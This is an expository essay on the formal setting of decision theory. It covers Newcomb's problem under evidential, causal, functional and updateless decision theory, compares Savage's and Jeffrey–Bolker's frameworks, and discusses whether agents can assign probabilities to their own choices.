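# The formal setting of decision theory: what to assume about agents, environments and logical uncertainty

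## What must be settled before a decision theory can give advice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The orthodox account is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarizes it as the view that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by the agent's own beliefs and desires. To follow that advice, an agent needs to know what its options are and how each one relates to the possible outcomes, and theorists disagree about how to specify both.

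The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the parts of a decision problem with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her acts are taking it and leaving it. The states are the things outside her control that affect how the walk goes, in this case whether or not it rains. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. An act and a state together yield an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how much she prefers it. Walking dry with free hands is worth 10 to her, walking dry with an umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she gets 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should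 take it.

The spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. Because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a fair coin toss between the best outcome and the worst. A second walker might rank the outcomes in the same order but with utilities of 8, 4 and 2. For her, carrying the umbrella is only as good as a one-in-three chance of the best outcome and a two-in-three chance of the worst, so leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

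Both calculations assume that the probability of rain is the same whether or not the agent carries an umbrella. Similar assumptions fail in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as states whose probability doesn't depend on whether he studies. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, therefore requires the states in a decision problem to be independent of the acts.

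"Independent" can mean two things here, and the best-known dispute in the field turns on the difference. In general form, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) read the supposition as ordinary conditional probability, P(o and A) divided by P(A). They choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility, and they leave the probability of everything that the act does not cause where it was. For umbrellas and exams the two readings agree.

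### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they differ, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor, meaning a part of the environment that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice or policy, has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time and dollars stand for utility.

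| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT conditions on each choice in turn. Given that it takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One box wins easily. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT value of one box. That is a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same probabilities two pages later.)

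An agent who follows CDT notes that its choice cannot now change what is in the opaque box. Let q be the agent's probability that this box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so an agent who is sure that the box is full has the same reason to take both as an agent who is sure that it is empty.

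One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some of them can concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT explains, that before the predictor makes its forecast it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box later is still irrational. Two newer theories start from this shift in focus from the act to something in place before it.

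Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An agent's decision function is the mathematical function that maps its beliefs and goals to an act, and more than one thing can compute it. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the function's output wherever anything computes or predicts that function. In Newcomb's problem, it therefore treats the forecast as varying with its choice. Taking one box is again worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

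Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates policies, which are functions from what the agent may observe to what it does. An agent who follows UDT chooses the policy that is best under its prior, the probabilities it holds before making any observation, and follows that policy whatever it then observes. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing informative before choosing, so a policy amounts to an act. One-boxing is the better policy if, under the prior, the forecast depends on the policy.

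### Setting and rule

The disagreement is about the setting of a decision problem as well as which of these four rules is right. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "decision theory". One is a framework, or setting, which consists of the mathematical objects and assumptions a theorist uses to state a decision problem before applying any rule for choosing. The other is a decision rule, which picks an option once the setting is in place. People who speak of "Savage's decision theory" conflate the two. Leonard Savage's framework keeps acts apart from states and gives probabilities only to states, while the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker treats acts, states and everything else as propositions in a single space. Many people identify the Jeffrey–Bolker framework with EDT because Jeffrey himself used that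 rule in it. But a theorist can also state CDT in this framework by changing how probabilities respond to the supposition that the agent acts.

A related view is that a decision theory has two parts: a translation of a described situation into a formal structure, and an algorithm that takes that structure and returns a choice. This view highlights the translation, which someone has to do anew for each problem and can get wrong.

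The same decision rule can give different advice depending on how a phrase like "right 99% of the time" is translated into probabilities. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and that a predictor writes "both" for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, so a follower of EDT who knows how this predictor works takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $0. For one-boxing to have an expected value of $990,000, the theorist needs a stronger reading, on which the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and also about 99% of two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares use this reading by making the predictor's accuracy a separate chance event in their model, with probability 0.99 whatever the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that has the umbrella example instead sets the probability of each choice given the matching prediction at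 90%. To calculate the probability of a full box given the choice, one also has to know how often the predictor expects one-boxing.

### What a setting has to include

A theorist must first decide whether the agent chooses a single act, a policy, or the program it runs. Listing the available acts is also difficult. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, and it is hard to say which others it "could have taken". They set this difficulty aside and assume that the problem specifies the set of actions. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer to have the agent choose among policies rather than acts, though the change makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

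The formal setting must also specify which things have probabilities. The CDT calculation above needed only a probability for the contents of the box. EDT divides by the probability of the act, so acts must have nonzero probabilities too. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that a person should not assign probabilities to the acts she is still deliberating about. If they are right, the denominator in the EDT formula is undefined. The objection would then rule out EDT, at least in this form, without relying on examples that involve predictors or boxes.

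Some decision theories also need causal and logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares write each theory as a procedure with inputs. EDT needs a probability distribution and the agent's observations. CDT also needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. FDT needs a larger graph whose arrows also show how the output of a computation bears on other things, such as a forecast of that output. Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for finding these extra arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the ordinary causal graph is also difficult to specify, because the standard treatment represents the agent's action by a single node, while a real action comes out of many transistors or neurons. If a machine might overheat and some actions take more computing than others, a graph with one node for the action may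 omit the facts that matter.

An agent's knowledge about itself can reverse a decision theory's advice even when the payoffs don't change. Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, and treats its own choice as no evidence about the other player's. The expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting, so EDT and CDT agents both defect. Now suppose the agent also knows that the two players are identical deterministic programs. Conditional on cooperating it gets 2, and conditional on defecting it gets 1, so an EDT agent switches to cooperating. A CDT agent still compares 2p with 2p + 1, so it still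 defects.

A setting must also limit what the environment may depend on. Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of what the agent will do. One could as easily describe a predictor that pays only agents who always pick the alphabetically first option, and who pick it because it comes first. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to show that someone can always construct a problem that rewards a bad rule. Before comparing winnings, a theorist therefore has to adopt a standard of fairness to decide whether such problems should count against the rules that lose in them.

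The remaining assumption is logical omniscience, which means that an agent is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. It is easy to miss because ordinary probability theory includes it. It does no harm in the umbrella example. But if a logically omniscient agent knows its own program and all of the program's inputs, it can deduce its act before it has chosen. Every other act then has probability zero, and conditioning on those acts makes no sense. An agent without omniscience can have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic or computation already settles. FDT relies on something of this kind. The agent's model contains a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that this variable will hopefully have most of its probability on 7336. The model also contains a variable for the output of the agent's own decision function,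 and the agent can reason with that variable without knowing its value.

### How a setting can decide a dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the philosopher James Joyce's idea that the rival theories share one account of value and differ in the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent evaluates its acts. On this view, an agent following EDT, CDT or FDT maximises expected utility, but each theory puts a different supposition in place of P_A. According to Schwarz, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour go further and hold that everyone should compute expected utility with Jeffrey's conditional probabilities, and that the two sides in Newcomb's problem differ only over whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which makes it independent of its usual causes. For example, if people would otherwise take a drug only out of concern for their health,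 an experimenter who pays them to take it makes their taking it independent of that concern.

If the agent's choice is an intervention, it is independent of whatever trait the predictor examined, so the probability q of a full box is the same whether the agent takes one box or two. The EDT formula then gives $1,000,000 × q for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. If the choice is not an intervention, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. The same formula then gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing instead.

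A two-boxer who accepts Meek and Glymour's account has to regard her own choice as an exception to the predictor's record. If her choice were independent of the trait that the predictor examined, the predictor could not track it, and the stipulated 99% accuracy could not hold for her. Many causal decision theorists would describe the case differently. They can grant that the choice is evidence about the box and accept 0.99 and 0.01 as correct conditional probabilities, but deny that conditional probabilities are the right guide to action. For them, the disagreement is about the rule. The same dispute can therefore be about the setting or the rule. The difference matters because facts about the agent could settle whether its choice is an intervention, but no such fact would settle which kind of probability ought to guide that choice.

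The dispute between CDT and FDT is more about the setting. Yudkowsky and Soares give followers of the two theories almost the same graph for Newcomb's problem. In both graphs, a single earlier node leads to the act and to the prediction. That node is the agent's predisposition in the CDT graph and the output of the agent's decision function in the FDT graph. Both agents set the value of one node and recompute everything downstream. The follower of CDT sets the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while the follower of FDT sets the earlier node, so the prediction changes with it. A causal decision theorist can accept every arrow in the FDT graph and all of the arithmetic, and still deny that an agent can choose the output of a function.

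## Should preferences be over acts or over propositions?

In Savage's framework an agent ranks acts, while in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework it ranks propositions, including propositions about its own acts. The choice of framework affects what can have a probability and what comparisons an agent must make. It also affects how much of the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem depends on how we first list the states.

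### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from a set of states and a set of consequences, which correspond to the states and outcomes of the umbrella problem. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home is the function that assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain. Events, which are sets of states, have probabilities, and consequences have utilities.

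Savage did not assume that the agent already has numerical probabilities or utilities. He assumed only a preference ordering over acts, laid down six axioms for it, and proved a representation theorem. If the ordering satisfies the axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s)),

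where the sums run over the states s. There is only one such P, and u is fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

We can infer a person's beliefs from her preferences between bets. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. Several of the axioms are meant to justify this inference. One requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she bets on. Another, state neutrality, requires that a consequence be equally good in every state. A third requires that she be able to split the states into events of arbitrarily small probability, for example by imagining repeated coin tosses.

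The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, which requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any event in which both acts have the same consequence. Suppose a wounded soldier must choose between a mild drug and a strong one. If he recovers, he goes home, which is worth 10 to him. If he relapses, the strong drug also has side effects.

| | Relapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 1 | 10 |
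| Strong drug | 0 | 10 |

By the sure-thing principle, his preference between the drugs should stay the same if we replace 10 with any other number in both rows. That is sensible if the drugs work equally often. But suppose he recovers with probability 0.5 on the mild drug and 0.9 on the strong one. The mild drug is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 and the strong drug 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he should take the strong one. If the army instead sends recovered soldiers back to the front, which is worth −10 to him, the mild drug is worth −4.5 and the strong one −9, so he should take the mild one. This reversal violates the sure-thing principle, even though both choices are sensible.

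The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* concludes that the principle is reasonable only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. This is awkward for Savage, who wanted to derive the agent's beliefs from its preferences. To choose states for which his axiom is plausible, the theorist must already know which states the agent believes are independent of its acts.

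### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem also needs the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. John Broome named this the rectangular field assumption. With two states (rain and no rain) and three consequences (dry with free hands, dry with an umbrella, and wet), there are 3² = 9 functions. The walker can perform only two of them. One of the other seven would leave her dry with free hands if it rains and wet if it does not.

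The theory can't drop these extra functions, because it uses preferences over them to infer what the agent believes. Leaving the umbrella at home is in effect a bet on dry weather, with "dry with free hands" as the prize. To find out whether the walker thinks dry weather is more likely than rain, Savage asks whether she prefers this act to its mirror image, an impossible act that leaves her soaked in dry weather and dry with free hands in rain.

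Describing consequences in more detail makes state neutrality more plausible, but it also increases the number of nonsensical acts the agent has to rank. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the consequence "I drink lemonade" violates state neutrality. The natural fix is to change the consequence to "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the rectangular field assumption then requires an act that has this consequence in the state where the weather is cold, which is a contradiction.

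Savage himself restricted his theory to small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* quotes the two proverbs he used to explain the restriction, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world the agent can always look before it leaps, because it can work out in advance what each act would lead to in each state. In a large world there are some problems it can't deal with until they arise.

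In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) describes a related distinction between grand-world problems, whose consequences include everything the agent cares about, and small-world problems, whose states and consequences are coarser. Savage designed his theory for grand worlds, but argued that it could also apply to a small world if the coarser description kept the right properties, in particular that the states are independent of the acts and that the value of a consequence does not depend on the state.

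Ordinary problems often lack both properties. In Bradley's example, a person deciding whether to buy health insurance lists "good health" and "poor health" as the states. The value of a given income may depend on her health, since a sick person has to pay for help that a healthy one does not need. Her health may also depend on whether she buys the policy, because people with insurance may take less care of themselves. To repair the description, she would have to replace "good health" and "poor health" with the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link insurance to health, which few buyers could list.

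Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats a small world as something people construct for an analysis. On his account, an expected-utility calculation is an argument that compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and the comparison fits some problems poorly. If Shafer is right, we need a reason to prefer one small world to another before we can rely on recommendations derived from either.

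### Newcomb's problem with two lists of states

The usual table for Newcomb's problem has the states "opaque box full" and "opaque box empty". Two-boxing dominates in this table because it pays $1,000 more in each state. But a theorist can describe the same situation with the states "predicted correctly" and "predicted incorrectly".

| | Predicted rightly | Predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
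| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. Let r be the probability that the prediction is right. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × r, and taking both is worth $1,000 × r + $1,001,000 × (1 − r), or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. Taking one box is better when r is above 0.5005. When r is 0.99, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but here they come from Savage's formula, which uses one unconditional probability for each state.

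In both tables, a state and an act together fix the payoff, so Savage's definitions of state, act and consequence allow either table. The requirement that states be independent of acts decides between them only once we say what kind of independence we mean.

If independence is probabilistic, the states "predicted rightly" and "predicted wrongly" are independent of the act, because the predictor is right 99% of the time whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. The states "full" and "empty" are not independent of the act, because the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

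If independence is causal, the verdicts reverse. The agent's act can't change what is already in the box, so "full" and "empty" pass. But the act affects whether the prediction is right. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, explains how Allan Gibbard adapted Savage's theorem to CDT by adding two conditions. The agent must be certain what each act would lead to in each state, in every respect it cares about. It must also be certain that the state would be the same whatever it did. Under these conditions, Savage's expected utility is the quantity that CDT tells an agent to maximise. "Predicted rightly" fails the second condition, so the table that favours one box is ruled out. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*,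 calls Savage's theory the leading example of a causal decision theory. But its causal content comes from the restriction on states, rather than from the axioms about preference. Someone who required only that states be probabilistically independent of acts could use the same axioms to defend one-boxing.

According to Bradley, Savage required states to be both causally and probabilistically independent of acts. No list of states for Newcomb's problem can satisfy both requirements. If the act affects neither the state nor the contents of the box, then each state must go with the same contents whichever act the agent performs. If the states are also probabilistically independent of the acts, the probability of a full box must be the same given one-boxing as given two-boxing. But the problem stipulates that it is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. Savage's theory therefore does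 not apply to the problem unless one of the requirements is dropped. Most philosophers who argue about dominance in Newcomb's problem have already dropped one, and they disagree about which one should be dropped.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's algebra of propositions

In Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), everything the agent believes or wants is a proposition, which we can think of as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It rains" and "I take the umbrella" are both propositions. There is no separate list of states, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if p and q belong to it, so do "not p", "p and q" and "p or q". The agent ranks all of them except the contradiction.

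The Jeffrey–Bolker framework also has no separate category of consequences. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as one example of a consequence. Broome points out that the swimmer may get cramp and may then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how probable the swimmer thinks these events are. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the value of every proposition depends on probabilities in this way, because the algebra is atomless, which means that any proposition except the contradiction divides into more specific ones without end.

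The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their conditional probabilities:

U(p) = Σ U(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where the propositions pᵢ are mutually exclusive and together cover p. Because the probabilities are already conditional on p, the agent doesn't need to find states that are independent of its acts. Take a person who may swim or stay at home.

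| Proposition | Probability P | Utility U | Product ν = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim with cramp | 0.1 | −10 | −1 |
| Swim without cramp | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Stay at home | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |

Given that she swims, she gets cramp with probability 0.2, so the utility of swimming is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2. The last column gives the same answer more quickly. It lists ν, which is a signed measure, meaning that it adds in the same way as probability but can be negative. "Swim" has a ν of −1 + 2 = 1 and a probability of 0.5, so its utility is 1/0.5 = 2. The utility of any proposition in the algebra is likewise a signed measure divided by a probability.

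*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) proves that if a preference ordering on a suitable atomless algebra is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies two more axioms, then some ν and P represent it.

The averaging axiom concerns two propositions that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers p to q, then "p or q" must lie strictly between them in its ranking, and if it is indifferent between p and q, it must also be indifferent between each of them and "p or q". For example, swimming has a utility of 2, which lies between the utilities of swimming with cramp and swimming without. Averaging is much weaker than the sure-thing principle, since it allows propositions to combine only with the probabilities they already have. It also excludes any proposition with probability zero, apart from the contradiction. If q had probability zero, "p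 or q" would have the same utility as p, but the axiom requires it to lie strictly between p and q.

The impartiality axiom replaces Savage's axiom about the size of prizes. Suppose p and q are incompatible and equally desirable. To test whether they are equally probable, the agent can compare "p or r" with "q or r", where r is a third proposition that is incompatible with both and better than either. If p is less probable than q, then "p or r" is better, because r is more likely given "p or r" than given "q or r". If the agent is indifferent between the two, then p and q are equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer for every suitable r.

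Jeffrey admitted that the impartiality axiom "is there because we need it". Broome adds that we can explain why the test works only by assuming the expected utility theory that the axiom is supposed to help derive, but he notes that the corresponding axiom in Savage has the same defect. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging alone allows a wider class of rankings, which impartiality narrows to those that a single probability and a single signed measure can generate.

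### Why the probabilities are not unique

In Savage's theory preferences determine a single probability function, but in Bolker's they usually don't. For example, suppose we add 0.05 times the corresponding value of ν to each of the swimmer's probabilities. The new probabilities still sum to 1, and dividing the same ν by them gives new utilities that rank the propositions in the same order.

| Proposition | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
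|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim without cramp | 0.40 | 5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Swim | 0.50 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Stay at home | 0.50 | −2 | 0.45 | −2.22 |
| Swim with cramp | 0.10 | −10 | 0.05 | −20 |

The order of the utilities is the same in both cases, and it stays the same when we include every other proposition in the algebra, as long as none has an old utility of −20 or less. But staying at home is more likely than swimming without cramp under the old probabilities and less likely under the new ones. The swimmer's preferences fit both assignments, so we can't infer from them even which of two propositions she finds more probable.

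By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, the permitted changes are those that replace U with (aU + b)/(cU + d), with some restrictions on the constants, and adjust the probabilities to match. In the table, a and d are 1, b is 0 and c is 0.05. *Probability is real and value is complex* represents these changes geometrically, with each proposition as a two-dimensional vector, so that a rotation changes probability and utility together.

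Savage can rule out such changes because his agent ranks many more gambles. It compares winning a prize if a coin lands heads with winning the same prize if it lands tails, whether or not the coin could really bring about the prize. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework lacks these comparisons because propositions keep the probabilities they have, so the preferences contain less information. The impossible acts that seemed to be a problem for Savage also make his probabilities unique.

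If the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Joyce restores uniqueness by adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable, and Bradley has shown that adding conditional propositions to the algebra also works. The loss of uniqueness is serious for economists who think that only preferences can reveal beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The loss matters much less to someone who thinks that people have beliefs as well as preferences and can report both.

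### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein argue for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework from the idea that an agent is one physical system among others. They think a framework for such an agent should contain every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself, a condition they call richness. They also think it should contain only what the agent thinks possible, which they call austerity.

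One argument against Savage's framework is that it is neither rich enough nor austere enough. It isn't rich enough because "I choose act f" is not an event, so the agent can't assign it a probability. It isn't austere enough because the rectangular field assumption makes the agent rank acts such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip. The Jeffrey–Bolker algebra includes propositions about the agent's acts and beliefs, and it leaves out whatever the agent gives probability zero.

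Commenters on the essay have objected, among other things, that Savage's terms are flexible enough to provide richness. An act is whatever the agent ranks, a state is whatever fixes a consequence together with the act, and a theorist can put facts about the agent into the states. The definitions do allow this, but using them this way makes the failure of austerity worse. If "I choose f" is part of a state, the rectangular field assumption requires a consequence for the act g in that state, so the agent has to consider what happens if it does g while choosing f. The states are also no longer independent of the acts.

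The same commenter suggests that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework demands more from the agent, because the things the agent ranks have so much structure. The umbrella problem gives this some support. In Savage's framework, the walker has to rank 9 acts. In Jeffrey–Bolker, the four combinations of weather and umbrella generate 15 propositions, excluding the contradiction, and she has to rank them all, including "it rains or I take the umbrella". However, she thinks all 15 propositions are possible, but not all of Savage's acts.

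The requirement of an atomless algebra is harder to reconcile with austerity, because real agents do not entertain endlessly finer propositions. Joyce defends such axioms by reading them as requiring only that a rational agent could extend its preferences to a finer algebra without becoming incoherent. He thinks this defence works for atomlessness and completeness but not for Savage's constant acts, which an agent may reasonably regard as impossible. That seems right, although it makes austerity a claim about which extensions an agent could accept rather than what it already has in mind.

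Another commenter proposes to avoid most of the structure by assuming the laws of probability and Jeffrey's averaging formula instead of deriving them from preferences. A theorist who is willing to take beliefs and desires as given loses little by doing this.

The objection about the word "today" uses an experiment that lasts seven days. Each day the agent picks one of two envelopes and then forgets doing so. On the first day the experimenter puts $100 in an envelope at random, and on each later day puts $100 in the envelope that the agent did not pick the day before. The agent cannot randomise. If it assigns probability one half to the money being in envelope 1 today, it expects to win $350 by always picking envelope 1, but it will win only $50 on average. If it thinks the money is probably not in envelope 1, it will pick envelope 2 every day, and then the money will nearly always be in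 envelope 1. The commenter concludes that "the money is in envelope 1 today" has no coherent probability and is not a proposition.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein reply that richness covers only propositions about which the agent has beliefs, and that a theorist must give "today" a precise meaning before including it. They could also have replied that the agent is in the same position every morning, so it makes the same choice every morning. Given that it picks envelope 1, the chance that today is the first day and that the money is in envelope 1 is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. The same holds for envelope 2. Each choice is therefore worth about $7.14 a day, or $50 over the week, which is correct. The problem came from looking for one probability that holds whatever the agent does, which the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not require.

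This answer needs propositions that are true on some days and false on others, so the elements of the algebra have to be sets of world-and-day pairs instead of sets of worlds. The commenter rejects that step, arguing that it replaces the stated experiment with a different one. The objection does show that the framework needs an addition when agents are uncertain what day it is, but Savage's framework would need one too.

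### Stating causal rules with propositions

Jeffrey's formula gives an act the utility that EDT assigns to it, but a theorist can use the formula without following EDT. Broome allows for this by distinguishing valuation from decision. His example is a government considering whether to expand the money supply when the public is good at predicting what it will do. Unexpected expansion raises employment, and expected expansion only causes inflation. Holding back changes nothing if the public expected it and causes a depression if the public did not. Expansion gives the better result whatever the public expects, so a causal theorist recommends it. Yet it would be good news to learn that the government was going to hold back, since the public has probably predicted it. Broome thinks Jeffrey's utilities correctly measure how good the news is, but do not settle what the government should do.

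Joyce proves a representation theorem that leaves open whether supposition is evidential or causal. He starts with an agent's rankings of propositions by likelihood and by desirability under various suppositions, and gives axioms under which a unique function P_A represents the agent's beliefs on the supposition that it does A. He requires P_A to be a probability function that makes A certain and gives any proposition X at least the probability that "X and A" had before. EDT adds an axiom that makes P_A the ordinary conditional probability given A, while CDT adds constraints that make P_A reflect the agent's causal beliefs.

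Newcomb's problem shows the two rules at work in one algebra. Suppose the agent thinks itself equally likely to take one box or both.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Conditional on taking one box, the probability of a full box is 0.495/0.5 = 0.99, and EDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal supposition holds the contents fixed, so the probability of a full box stays at 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5 under either act. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both $501,000. Both ways of supposing satisfy Joyce's requirements and start from the same propositions and probabilities.

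Brad Armendt based his causal theory on a framework by Peter Fishburn, which assumes that for any two events there is an act the agent would prefer to perform given one event rather than the other. Joyce objects that no such act exists if one event is an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and the other is a thousand years of peace. Bradley, like Joyce, works with propositions. He derives a version of CDT in a framework that extends Jeffrey's, and recovers Savage's theory there by adding special assumptions about the objects of choice. A theorist who starts from propositions can therefore still use Savage's tables whenever a problem fits them.

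Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein concede that some versions of CDT within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework conflict with a strong reading of austerity. The conflict arises, for example, when an agent faces a perfect predictor. If the agent is certain that the prediction is right, "I take both boxes and the opaque box is full" has probability zero, and an austere algebra leaves it out. EDT doesn't need this proposition. But a causal theorist who holds the contents fixed while supposing that the agent takes both boxes has to give it a positive probability and count the $1,001,000 that comes with it. The causal theorist must therefore put the proposition back into the algebra, even though the agent is certain that it is false.

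## Can an agent have beliefs about its own choice?

In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns probabilities to its own acts. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi reject such probabilities, a view known as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, contrasts two reactions to this thesis. Spohn expected that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under their own control. Alan Hájek ends a paper against the thesis by predicting his own choice, saying he is highly confident, though not certain, that he will now have a glass of red wine.

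The thesis covers only the choice an agent is making now. Its defenders usually accept that she can predict what she will do next week, and that other people can predict what she will do now.

### Betting on one's own acts

One of Spohn's arguments is that act probabilities don't affect choice, because a decision maker picks the act she likes best however probable she thinks it is. This is true in Savage's framework, and it is true in Jeffrey's as long as the act's probability isn't zero. If the swimmer becomes half as confident that she will swim, without changing her mind about what swimming would be like, ν and P both halve and their ratio stays the same.

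Spohn also argues from bets. Suppose act A is worth $5 to an agent and act B is worth $8. Someone offers her a bet that costs $100 and returns $104 if she does A. With the bet, A is worth $9, so she accepts and does A. A second bet, offered instead of the first, costs $1 and returns $3 if she does A. It would raise A's value only to $7, so she refuses. If her betting reflected a probability for A, that probability would have to be above 100/104, or about 0.96, for her to accept the first bet and below 1/3 for her to refuse the second, which is impossible.

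Levi's version uses a payment scheme designed to reveal beliefs. The agent names a number p and receives 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if a proposition is true and 1 − p² dollars if it is false. Someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.7 does best by naming 0.7, which gives her an expected $0.79, compared with $0.70 for naming 1. But if the proposition is that she herself will do A, she can name 1, do A, and collect a dollar. An agent who prefers A will do that, so the scheme always gives A a probability of 1 and the alternative 0.

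Wlodek Rabinowicz, and Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), reply that offering a bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure. On their account, the agent expected to do B before the first bet, and the $4 gain changed her plans. Rabinowicz adds that Spohn's argument would also rule out probabilities for next week's acts, since a large enough gain would change those too. James Joyce replies that Levi's scheme shows what the agent believes once she has made up her mind, when nobody denies that she is certain. Anyone who takes bets only as evidence of belief can accept both replies, but Levi identifies probabilities with betting rates, and a theorist who does so can't say that the bet measures them badly.

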